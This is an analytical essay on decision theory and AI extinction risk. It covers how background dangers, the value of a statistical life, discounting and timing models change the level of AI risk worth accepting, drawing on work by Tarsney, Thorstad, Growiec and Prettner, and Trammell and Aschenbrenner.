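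Most gambles do not dominate refusal. Tarsney considers a choice that saves two lives or causes one death with equal chance. Refusing rules out a death, and accepting may save lives, so neither option dominates. Suppose that other events will add or remove an unknown number of lives, independently of this choice, and pick any target for the total. Accepting helps meet the target if the gamble wins and the other events alone would have fallen short by no more than two lives. It hurts if the gamble loses and the other events alone would have met the target with less than one life to spare.

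Winning and losing are equally likely, so only the sizes of these two ranges matter, and the range where accepting helps is twice as wide. If the background risk is spread widely enough that its probability density barely changes over three lives, the other events are about twice as likely to fall in the wider range. Accepting then raises the chance of reaching every target, so it dominates refusing.

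The difficulty is in the tails, where outcomes are extreme and rare. Far below the average, each outcome is less likely than the one just above it, which favors the narrower range. Under a normal distribution, the density falls by a larger fraction with each step away from the center, so the narrower range eventually has the advantage and accepting does not dominate. Under a Laplace distribution, the density falls by the same fraction with each step, and background noise with a standard deviation of about three lives is enough for accepting to dominate.

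Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that whenever option X has a higher average than option Y, there is some independent noise Z for which X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. Adding further independent noise never undoes this. Noise with a finite average can make an option dominate only if that option has the higher average.

The amount of noise required depends heavily on the noise's tails. For a flip that loses 10 or wins 12 dollars, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of 3,525 dollars, 99% of which comes from a normal distribution. For the less favorable flip that loses 10 or wins 11, Mu and colleagues need a standard deviation of only 156 dollars with Laplace noise. Mu and colleagues define a gamble's riskiness as the reciprocal of the level of risk aversion, r, at which a person with exponential utility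 is indifferent to the gamble. Accepting the gamble dominates rejecting it whenever its riskiness is no larger than a measure of how slowly the noise's lower tail thins out. By their formula, a flip that loses 40 or wins 50 dollars needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 284 dollars.

In the previous section, the same flip was unacceptable to the log-utility owner of 100, and background risk only made the owner more cautious. The results differ because the background risk there was limited to plus or minus 50. With such a limit, accepting the flip can lead to a worse outcome than any possible after refusing, so accepting cannot dominate. The noise in these theorems has no lower limit, so it can make wealth negative, where log utility is undefined.

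Exponential utility is defined for negative wealth, and background risk is supposed to leave the choices of someone with this utility unchanged. Yet the theorems appear to require everyone to accept the flip. With this noise, anyone cautious enough to refuse the flip on its own has an expected utility of minus infinity whether they accept or refuse, so expected utility cannot rank the two choices.

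Real wealth has limits, but a person's losses may also stop at some floor, as with limited liability. Mu and colleagues show that normally distributed background risk is then enough. If wealth averages $100,000 and cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation of $3,319 makes it dominant to accept the coin flip that loses $10 or wins $11. They compare this with $100,000 invested in an index fund, whose value after a year has a standard deviation of about $15,000. Anyone who faces that much risk and still refuses the flip is either choosing a dominated option or judging the flip without considering their other risks.

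### Tarsney's use of noise in ethics

Tarsney applies the idea to people who want to do as much good as possible and who judge an action partly by the total value in the resulting world. They don't know how much value the universe already contains, because it may hold vast numbers of beings with good or bad lives and its size has no known upper limit. Their uncertainty is therefore enormous and probably has thick tails. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a thick-tailed distribution ends up with thick tails overall, because far from the center that distribution accounts for nearly all of the probability.

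Tarsney uses this to defend a very permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable unless another stochastically dominates it. Without background noise, the rule would allow a person to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But with enough noise, it requires people to choose the option with the highest expected value in most ordinary decisions.

One of Tarsney's examples uses Laplace noise with a 95% chance of falling between −500 and 500 lives. A gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability q of saving two lives. Its average is positive when q is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing when q is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its average is positive when q is above 0.025%, but it dominates only when q is above about 0.3%. Under the dominance rule, people may therefore decline some gambles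 that depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

Tarsney accepts that it looks implausible at first for distant galaxies to affect whether someone ought to take a gamble on Earth. The best reply is that the galaxies change how often the gamble makes the difference between reaching a given total and missing it, even though they don't change what the gamble does.

### Why extinction is different

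The theorems assume that the background noise adds the same amount whether the gamble succeeds or fails. Extinction breaks this assumption for someone who cares about humanity's future. Much of the background noise is uncertainty about how well that future will go, and if humanity dies out, there is no later good or bad luck to add.

Suppose that extinction has a value of zero and that every future in which humanity survives is better than that. A gamble has a 1% chance of causing extinction and otherwise greatly improves the future. Refusing it is practically certain to lead to a future worth at least some value just above zero, but accepting it has at most a 99% chance of doing so. Accepting therefore does not dominate refusing, however uncertain the future is and however large the improvement. Accepting may still be the better choice, but that again depends on how much the person values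 the gain and fears the loss. If some surviving futures are worse than extinction, dominance becomes possible, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

Most of the noise in Tarsney's argument would remain after human extinction, because it comes from value elsewhere in the universe. Someone who cares about all of that value equally could treat extinction as a very large but ordinary loss. Even then, the noise would have to be comparable in size to that loss. For example, with Laplace noise and a 1% chance of extinction, accepting the risk can dominate refusing it only if the noise's average deviation is at least about a fifth of the value extinction would destroy. A government that cares mainly about its own citizens cannot use this argument, because the noise that matters to it would end if they died.

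## What changes when the other danger could end everything?

The wealth results depend on people surviving their losses, because most of the added caution comes from the fear of being left with very little. If a pandemic kills everyone, it makes no difference whether an AI system fails or succeeds.

Let holding back be worth S if humanity survives, let a successful AI system be worth G, and give extinction a value of zero. Some other danger causes extinction with probability b, independently of the AI and whatever the actor decides. The two choices are then worth

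Holding back: (1 − b) × S

Building: (1 − b) × (1 − p) × G

The factor (1 − b) appears in both lines, so it cancels when we compare them. Building is better whenever (1 − p) × G exceeds S, which gives

p* = 1 − S/G

With S = 1 and G = 1.25, p* is 20%. If b is 30%, holding back is worth 0.7, and building at a 20% risk is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.25, which is also 0.7. The acceptable AI risk is still 20% because the other danger shrinks both the gain and the loss by 30%. In the coin flip, the background risk increased the loss by a larger proportion than the gain.

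This follows from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If someone prefers one option to another, adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both should not reverse the preference. Extinction from another cause is such an outcome because it is the same whether or not anyone built the AI. A recession doesn't qualify, since how much money a household has afterwards still depends on the shares it chose.

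For some people who break the axiom, p* is also the same at every b. An example is anyone who judges a gamble by the worse of two draws, the rule that made people bolder about the coin flip. This rule squares each chance of survival, which lowers p* to 1 − √0.8, or about 10.6%, but (1 − b)² still cancels, just as (1 − b) did.

A higher b does make the decision less important. If p is 10%, building is worth 0.125 more than holding back when b is zero, but only 0.0875 more when b is 30%. The earlier argument that biotechnology makes superintelligence less important relies on this effect.

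The two dangers must also be independent. If they are, and p is 20% and b is 30%, humanity has a 56% chance of surviving both. If the AI catastrophe could happen only in futures where the other danger would have killed everyone, the chance of survival would be 70%, and building the AI would add no risk. If the two dangers never struck in the same future, the chance would be 50%. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should therefore prefer two fatal risks to occur in the same futures, even though temperate people prefer to keep two risks to their wealth apart.

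How forecasters state a risk matters for the same reason. A 20% risk of AI catastrophe might mean 20% of the futures in which nothing else kills everyone, as in the formula above, or 20% of all futures, on top of the 30% lost to the other danger. Under the second definition, p* falls to 14%, because 14% of all futures is 20% of the remaining 70%. *Willingness to Pay for Environmental Health Risk Reductions* (Dockins, Maguire and Simon, 2006) describes the same ambiguity in research on ordinary deaths. The economists Mary Evans and Kerry Smith tested the two definitions on survey data about older Americans and found that neither described how everyone thinks about several risks at once.

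### Putting a number on extinction

The formula needs values for S and G on a scale where extinction is zero. The utility curves that economists usually apply to wealth don't supply them. The most common is power utility,

u(c) = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where c is consumption and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the same γ as in r = γ/w. The logarithm takes the place of this formula when γ is 1. If γ is below 1, as with the square root, utility falls to zero as consumption falls to zero. If γ is 1 or more, utility falls to minus infinity.

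Suppose we treat extinction as zero consumption and γ is at least 1. If the AI has any chance of causing catastrophe, building it has an expected utility of minus infinity, so p* is zero no matter how much good the AI would do. But if there is any chance of extinction from another cause, holding back also has an expected utility of minus infinity, and the theory can't compare the two choices. Since nobody can rule out every other cause of extinction, the curve gives no usable threshold.

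Treating extinction as a tiny amount of consumption doesn't help, because the answer depends on which amount we pick. With log utility and an AI that would double consumption, p* is 9.1% if extinction counts as a thousandth of today's consumption and 4.8% if it counts as a millionth.

It is better to treat death as a separate state with its own value. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that people need to live, and use

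u(c) = (c^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

Utility is then zero at subsistence, positive above it and zero after death. As consumption grows, utility can rise without limit if γ is 1 or less, but it stays below 1/(γ − 1) if γ is above 1. For example, when γ is 2, utility is 1 − 1/c, which approaches 1 as c grows.

The upper limit has a large effect on p*. The table assumes that people now consume ten times the subsistence level and that a successful AI raises their consumption for as long as humanity survives. It uses the four values of γ that Growiec and Prettner consider.

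| γ | p* if AI doubles consumption | p* if AI multiplies it by 100 | Limit of p* as consumption grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32% | 86% | 100% |
| 1 | 23% | 67% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 29% | 32% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 10% |

When γ is 2, people at ten times subsistence have 90% of the highest possible utility. Even unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 10%, so it can't justify more than a 10% risk of losing everything. At a hundred times subsistence, the limit is 1%. People should therefore accept less extinction risk for more consumption as they get richer.

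Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, which most estimates of individual risk aversion support. They conclude that a benevolent planner might refuse to develop AI that can do all human work if its extinction risk could not be reduced to zero. But they warn that γ in their formula describes both how evenly people want to spread their consumption over time, which economists have measured, and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, which economists have not. The calculation also counts only consumption, and a limit on the value of consumption does not account for the benefit of an AI that let people live much longer.

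### The value of a statistical life

Economists have studied a similar trade for individuals, who often accept a small risk of death for money. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount a person will pay for a small reduction in the chance of dying, divided by that reduction. Someone who would pay 50 dollars to remove a risk of one in 100,000 has a VSL of 5 million dollars. The same person would accept roughly that much extra risk for 50 dollars, so a person with a lower VSL would accept more risk for the same amount.

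Let p now be the risk of dying in a workplace accident and b the chance of dying from any other cause in the same period. The chance of surviving both is (1 − p)(1 − b). Write u for the utility of wealth while alive and d for the utility of wealth left to heirs, with u' and d' for the slopes of the two curves. Removing a little of the accident risk is worth (1 − b)(u − d) per unit of risk, because it helps only if nothing else kills the person. Giving up a dollar costs u' if the person lives and d' if the person dies. Dividing the benefit by the expected cost of a dollar gives

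VSL = (1 − b)(u − d) / [(1 − p)(1 − b)u' + (1 − (1 − p)(1 − b))d']

If the person doesn't care about money after death, d and d' are zero. The factor (1 − b) then cancels, leaving u / [(1 − p)u'], so the other danger doesn't affect the VSL. This is the neutrality result applied to one person instead of humanity.

The standard VSL formula also contains no second derivative of utility. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) points out that the formula therefore does not include r, the usual measure of caution about money. Knowing that someone is cautious with investments tells us little by itself about how much risk of death they will accept.

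For people who care about their heirs, the two kinds of risk have opposite effects. Suppose someone values survival at $5 million and values a dollar left to heirs a fifth as much as a dollar to spend.

| Accident risk p | Other risk b | VSL (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 1% | 4.99 |
| 0 | 30% | 4.61 |
| 30% | 0 | 6.58 |

A high accident risk raises the VSL because the person will probably die and have less use for the money. The economists John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser called this the "dead anyway" effect in 1996. A high risk from other causes also makes money less useful to the person, but it makes removing the accident risk less useful too, since something else may kill them. Economists call this second effect the "why bother" effect, and in the example it outweighs the lower value of money.

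*Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) finds that background risks of death lower the VSL under reasonable assumptions about how people value wealth and bequests. Large risks can lower it substantially, but small ones have a negligible effect, as in the table.

Either effect can weaken or reverse. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that the dead-anyway effect disappears if people can freely buy life insurance and annuities, because they can move money to where it is worth most. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) show that people who can't buy life insurance may value a dollar more if they die than if they live, because their families would lose their wages. A higher risk of death then makes them less willing to pay for safety.

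The evidence on real choices is thin. Dockins and colleagues, who reviewed it for the US Environmental Protection Agency, found some support for the dead-anyway effect but no reliable estimate of its size. In *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, DeShazo and Cameron surveyed more than 1,600 people about programs to prevent eleven serious health threats. People who thought they were at high risk from other illnesses were less willing to pay for a program against a given threat. That fits the why-bother effect, but DeShazo and Cameron suggest that people were shifting their spending toward the larger danger. A government with a fixed safety budget might likewise spend less on AI safety because it fears a pandemic, but this would give it no reason to accept a riskier AI system.

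Human extinction would leave no one to benefit from AI, so the why-bother effect does not arise and the neutrality result holds exactly. If the other danger would destroy only one country, some of the benefits of AI would still reach people elsewhere. If the country's government cares about those people, a higher chance that the country will be destroyed anyway could raise the AI risk that the government should accept.

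### Benefits soon, losses later

The other danger cancels out of the comparison because it reduces the value of both choices by the same proportion. It no longer cancels out if the benefits of AI would arrive within a few years while an AI catastrophe would destroy a future lasting thousands of years. This is because a danger that continues year after year shortens that future but barely affects benefits that people receive almost at once.

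Suppose that each year of human survival is worth one unit and that the other dangers have a constant hazard rate h. As Growiec and Prettner note, extinction is then certain eventually, and humanity can expect to last 1/h years. A hazard of 0.1% a year gives 1,000 years, and 1% a year gives 100. Suppose also that AI quickly brings benefits worth B years of life as it is now, after which life goes on as before with the same hazard. An AI catastrophe would destroy the remaining 1/h years, so the gamble is worth taking if B exceeds p × (1/h). This gives

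p* = B × h

If the benefits are worth ten years, p* is 1% when the hazard is 0.1% a year and 10% when it is 1% a year. These figures assume that people receive the benefits before any catastrophe. If they receive them only when the AI succeeds, p* is 0.99% and 9.1% respectively. A tenfold increase in the other dangers justifies about ten times as much AI risk, even though AI does nothing to reduce them.

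The argument applies only to benefits that don't last as long as humanity does. An AI that made every future year 25% better would again have a p* of 20% at any hazard, because a shorter future would also mean fewer years of the improvement. A developer can therefore use the argument for a cure that saves people who are ill today, but not for a promise of permanent abundance.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a closely related argument about the value of reducing extinction risk in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who consider that risk high also think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

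In his simplest model, each century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century it is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand. Removing one percentage point of risk from the present century is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. Preventing one catastrophe achieves less in a very dangerous world because another is likely to follow soon. By the same calculation, accepting an extra percentage point of AI risk loses less value in a more dangerous world.

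The usual reply is that the danger will not last. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes this "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Surviving this century would then secure a very long future. Thorstad's own calculations show how much the length of the dangerous period matters. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century.

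The AI threshold, p*, also depends on how long the other danger lasts. A 30% chance of extinction in every century is a hazard of about 0.36% a year, which gives a p* of 3.6% for benefits worth ten years. If the 30% risk applies only to the next century and the hazard then falls to 0.001% a year, humanity can expect to last about 70,000 years, and p* falls to about 0.014%. An actor who expects the danger to persist should therefore accept about 250 times as much AI risk as one who expects it to fall after a century, even though both see the same danger over the next hundred years. An official who cites today's dangers to justify a gamble for near-term benefits must also believe that those dangers will continue long after the AI succeeds.

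Thorstad doubts that the other dangers will end soon, because the main ones come from new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. He finds the hope that humanity will become wiser too vague to explain such a large fall in risk. He takes more seriously an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of danger when most of the worst risks come from technology. Thorstad's paper leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper complained that this possibility is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. The objection is fair, but someone who relies on it is assuming that AI would remove the other dangers, and so is no longer treating them as fixed.

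Uncertainty about the hazard also lowers p*. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a common estimate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be right, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. For benefits worth ten years, p* is then about 0.18%. Averaging the two hazards first would give 0.55%, which is too high because most of the expected future lies in the case where the hazard is low. The lower estimate should therefore have more influence, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues.

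The hazard has less effect on p* for someone who discounts the future. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, the value of the future is roughly 1/(h + 0.01), and p* becomes B × (h + 0.01). Raising the hazard from 0.1% to 1% then raises p* from 11% to 20%. The effect is smaller because impatience makes this person willing to accept a large AI risk even when the hazard is low.

### Disasters that leave survivors

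Most wars and climate disasters would leave people alive but poorer. For those dangers, the earlier case for caution applies again if people would also survive the AI's failure.

In this example, utility follows the bounded curve 1 − 1/c and people live at ten times subsistence. A successful AI adds 10 to their consumption, and a failure takes away 5, perhaps by causing a financial collapse or wrecking the power grid. Without any other danger, success raises utility by 0.05 and failure lowers it by 0.10, so p* is 33%. An even chance of a war that takes away 3 changes this result. After the war, an AI failure would cut survivors' consumption from 7 to 2, lowering their utility by 0.357, more than three times the peacetime loss. The gain from success rises only to 0.084. Averaging the gains and losses over war and peace lowers p* to 23%.

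The same war has the opposite effect if the AI's failure would kill everyone:

| What an AI failure does | p* without the war | p* with an even chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5 from survivors | 33% | 23% |
| Causes extinction | 5.3% | 7.1% |

Poorer survivors value the AI's benefits more, and they have slightly less to lose by dying. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt likewise find that a background risk to individuals' money lowers their VSL, so they accept a greater risk of death for a given payment. The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that the AI adds a fixed amount to consumption. If the AI instead doubled consumption in both war and peace, p* for extinction would still rise, to about 6.5%.

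A government that expects a war or a climate disaster therefore has a reason to be more careful with AI systems whose failures its people would survive. The poverty that follows such a disaster is not a reason to refuse a risk of extinction from AI, and may even be a reason to accept slightly more of that risk.

### A weakened world is easier to destroy

A disaster can also make an AI accident more dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes how a series of disruptions can weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock sets off failures that spread between systems and end in irreversible collapse. In that account AI causes the disruptions, but a war or a pandemic could do similar damage. An AI accident that a healthy society could contain might then be fatal because hospitals are full, supply chains have broken down and governments no longer cooperate.

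Suppose that a new system has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. A healthy world fails to recover from such an accident 10% of the time, so p is 1%. A world damaged by war fails to recover 60% of the time, so p there is 6%. If the chance of war is 30%, the overall risk is

p = 10% × (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%) = 2.5%

To isolate this effect, assume that the world would eventually recover from the war itself, so that its long-run future is worth the same with or without one. If successful AI would make that future 2% better, the acceptable risk, p*, is about 2% however likely war is. But the actual risk, p, rises with the chance of war. The gamble is therefore worth taking if war is impossible, but not if the chance of war is 30%, and the decision changes at about 19%. An actor who considers only how other dangers affect p*, and keeps using a peacetime estimate of p, will miss this effect.

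The size of the effect depends on how much worse a damaged world would cope with an AI accident, which nobody has measured. If the damage is temporary, the effect also gives the actor a reason to wait. Suppose war has already broken out, recovery will take ten years, and humanity can otherwise expect to last another 1,000 years. Delaying the AI for ten years gives up 2% of the value of those years, or about a fifth of a year. But it also reduces p from 6% to 1%, which saves about 50 years of expected human survival.

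## How much AI risk is worth taking if AI could remove the other dangers?

In the examples so far, the AI has not changed the other danger. Many people who want to build advanced AI soon also believe that a successful system would prevent pandemics, keep the peace or otherwise make extinction much less likely. If they are right, the other danger no longer cancels out of the comparison.

Let holding back again be worth S if humanity survives, let success be worth G, and give extinction a value of zero. Suppose that a successful AI arrives in time to remove the background risk b completely. The two choices are then worth

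Holding back: (1 − b) × S

Building: (1 − p) × G

Only the first line now contains (1 − b), so the threshold becomes

p* = 1 − (1 − b) × S/G

Suppose the AI would remove the other danger. With S = 1 and G = 1.25, the highest AI risk worth accepting (p*) is 20% when the risk from the other danger (b) is zero, 28% when b is 10%, and 44% when b is 30%. If the AI has no effect on the other danger, p* is 20% in all three cases. If safety were the AI's only benefit, G would equal S and p* would equal b. An actor should then accept up to a 10% risk from AI to escape a 10% risk from something else.

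This formula compares building now with never building. Most actors can also build later, when they may know how to do it more safely, and that option greatly lowers the threshold.

### Building now or building later

Delaying the AI adds to the state risk from the other dangers but may reduce the transition risk from the AI. A short model shows how to balance the two risks.

Suppose that the other dangers have a constant hazard rate h, that an AI built in year t causes extinction with probability p(t), and that a successful AI ends every danger for good. The actor cares only about whether humanity reaches that safe state, and not about when. The chance of surviving until year t is e^(−ht), so the chance of a good outcome from building in year t is

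W(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The rate at which this chance changes with t is

W'(t) = e^(−ht) × [−p'(t) − h × (1 − p(t))]

Waiting helps as long as the bracket is positive, which means as long as

−p'(t) / (1 − p(t)) > h

The left-hand side is the yearly percentage gain in the AI's chance of success. For example, if another year of safety research would raise that chance from 80% to 82%, the gain is 2.5%. Waiting that year is then worthwhile unless the chance that one of the other dangers strikes during it is more than about 2.4%.

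Now suppose that AI risk falls at a constant rate k, so that −p' equals k × p. The best time to build comes when k × p equals h × (1 − p), which gives

p* = h / (h + k)

Suppose AI risk falls by 10% a year (k) while an actor waits to deploy its system. The level of AI risk at which it should stop waiting (p*) is about 1% if the yearly risk of other catastrophes (h) is 0.1%, and about 9% if that risk is 1%. An actor whose system carries a 20% risk today should therefore wait about 30 years in the first case and 8 in the second. Waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96% in the first case but only to 84% in the second, because the risk of another catastrophe during the wait offsets most of the reduction in AI risk.

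With a constant hazard, extinction is certain eventually, so almost any gamble is better than never building. Yet a hazard of 0.1% a year justifies a risk of only 1% when the actor can wait. An official who argues that humanity cannot survive forever without AI has given a good reason to build it at some point, but almost no reason to build it this year. (Bostrom's 2026 paper also counts the people who die of ordinary causes during the wait, which raises the threshold.)

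### Actors who fear for their own survival

A country threatened by nuclear war might face a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, while humanity as a whole faces 0.1%. If its government cares mainly about its own country, it will deploy an AI that removes this danger but has a 9% chance of causing extinction, a risk that every country would bear. Humanity as a whole should wait until the risk from AI falls to 1%.

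This difference can make it harmful to publish safety techniques. Suppose a careful developer will have a system with a 1% risk in ten years, and a frightened government could build one today with a 40% risk. The government will deploy only once its risk is down to 9%. If that risk falls by a tenth each year, this will take about 15 years, and the developer's system will have made the world safe by then. The total risk, including ten years of other dangers, is about 2%. But if the developer publishes a technique that cuts the government's risk to 8%, the government deploys at once, and the total risk rises to 8%.

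The example depends on the careful developer finishing first. If nobody else were going to make the world safe, the government would eventually deploy at 9% anyway, and publishing the technique would lower the risk slightly. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a safety technique private only if publishing it would bring forward a dangerous deployment that something else would have prevented.

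### How large are the other dangers?

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. That leaves about 7% for all other causes, or about 0.07% a year. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, p* is about 0.7%.

Most of that 7% comes from technologies that are still developing. Ord gives engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers from human activity one chance in 30 each. He puts nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each, and all natural causes together at one in 10,000. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that the state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, total only about 0.003% a year.

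Other forecasters give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term predictions. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. Subtracting one median from the other gives a rough estimate of 0.6% for all other causes. The superforecasters' separate figures for nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters add up to only 0.09%.

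| Dangers counted | Chance | Hazard per year | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all non-AI causes | 7% in a century | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Ord, non-AI state risks | 0.3% in a century | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, all non-AI causes | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Superforecasters, named causes | 0.09% by 2100 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a milder kind of disaster, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. That leaves about 5% for other causes, or 0.07% a year, the same rate as Ord's.

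But most of those other catastrophes would leave survivors. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe on this scale was about 54 times as likely as extinction through nuclear war. For AI, the ratio was only about six. If one in 50 of the non-AI catastrophes ended in extinction, p* would be about 0.01%. An actor whose aim is to avoid the deaths of a tenth of humanity can use the higher hazard, but must then include AI disasters of that size in p.

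None of these figures is precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord meant his numbers to show only the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and that the risk of nuclear war had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine. Neither change affects the 7% much, because both risks were a small part of it. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that some forecasts of existential risk differ more than tenfold and that nobody has good data on how well people forecast so far ahead. It gives more weight to Ord's figures than to the surveys, and puts the risk from AI at 50% by 2100 and the risk from everything else at about 5%.

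Suppose human-level AI would have a 60% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrived in 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrived in 2050, and that in either case success would make further catastrophes impossible. Arrival in 2030 would then give a 40% chance of a good outcome. Waiting until 2050 would give a 50% chance if no other catastrophe happened first. Hurrying would therefore be better only if the chance of another catastrophe in those 20 years were more than one in five, since 0.8 × 50% is 40%. One in five over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, roughly 15 times Ord's figure.

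If the other dangers are as likely as Ord estimates, the chance that one of them causes a disaster in those twenty years is only about 1.5%, and waiting would give a 49% chance of a good outcome. Hurrying would be right only if twenty more years of work lowered the AI risk by less than about 0.7 percentage points. In some versions of the calculation, greater pessimism about AI strengthens the case for waiting. If the AI risk is 99% in 2030 and 90% in 2050, waiting makes success ten times as likely, and the chance of another disaster would have to be 90% to cancel that gain.

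### Dangers that arrive with new technology

The timing model assumes the risk from other dangers is constant over time, but much of the risk in Ord's list would come from new inventions. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the combined risk from such technologies at about 8% this century, close to Ord's figure for AI. It says the best argument for building AI sooner is that humanity must face the AI risk whenever AI arrives, but will have AI's help with the other technologies only if AI comes first.

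Suppose that a new biotechnology will arrive in ten years and bring a one-time 8% risk of extinction, and that AI risk falls by 10% a year. If the AI risk is 15% today, it will be about 5.5% just before the biotechnology arrives. Building the AI then gives about a 94.5% chance of survival. Waiting longer means facing the 8% risk first, which limits the chance of survival to 92% at best, so the AI should be built before the biotechnology arrives.

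If the AI risk is 50% today, it will be about 18% after ten years. Building AI just before the biotechnology arrives would then give an 82% chance of survival. Waiting another 30 years would give about 91%, so it would be better to face the biotechnology without AI's help. The argument for building AI first is therefore strongest when AI is already fairly safe, and many of the people most worried about AI think it isn't.

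Governments may also be able to delay the biotechnology or speed up vaccines and disease surveillance. Bostrom called this approach differential technological development. It could remove the reason for hurrying without shortening the time for AI safety research. But countries would have to cooperate to delay a technology that any of them could develop.

### Faster growth as a way out of danger

AI is one of many technologies that could make the world safer or more dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask how the speed of technological progress as a whole affects humanity's chance of long-run survival.

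They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard over all future time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is e^(−X). A stage of development with a hazard of 0.1% a year adds about 2% to X if it lasts 20 years, but only 1% if it lasts ten. Faster progress may bring a dangerous stage sooner, but it also shortens it.

In this model, faster technological progress therefore can't raise the total risk. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress lowers X. If it never does, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever at a level of technology with any hazard also makes catastrophe certain.

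This leaves open whether the world will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting it is that safety becomes more attractive as people get richer. In their fuller model, society chooses what share x of its potential consumption A to use, and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than both α and 1. More advanced technology raises the hazard, and a larger sacrifice lowers it. While people are poor, they consume everything and the hazard rises. Later, another dollar of consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so they give up enough consumption to make the hazard fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. The hazard falls fast enough for permanent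 survival to be possible only if γ is above 1, the case in which the value of consumption has an upper limit. Technology raises the hazard directly in this version, which answers Thorstad's objection to an earlier draft.

In the paper's main simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would avoid about 1.1% of cumulative risk and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

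On these figures, someone who cares only about long-run survival should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to about 1.1% from an AI that moves all technology forward by ten years. If the AI instead made humanity permanently safe at once, and the only alternative was never to build it, the limit would be 35%. The second AI justifies about thirty times as much risk because it removes all of the other danger, not just ten years' worth.

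### When progress itself is the danger

So far the model covers only state risk, but much of the danger from advanced AI may be transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk by making the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new development carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, so speed has no direct effect on the total risk. If ζ is above 1, two risky developments are more dangerous together than one after the other, so speeding up raises the total risk unless safety policy responds.

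A good policy response can reverse that result. Faster development gives society a stronger reason to spend on safety, and some measures protect against many risks at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, works equally well no matter how many laboratories are experimenting. With the values of β and γ from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, speeding up development after society has started to limit the risk lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 5. But they acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this effect, because other precautions, such as protective equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory. Testing an AI model is probably more like buying protective equipment, since each new model needs new tests.

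In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is usually above zero and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that this rate may be finite because faster growth can increase transition risk. A society can therefore grow too fast to minimize risk, even though stopping growth altogether would be more dangerous.

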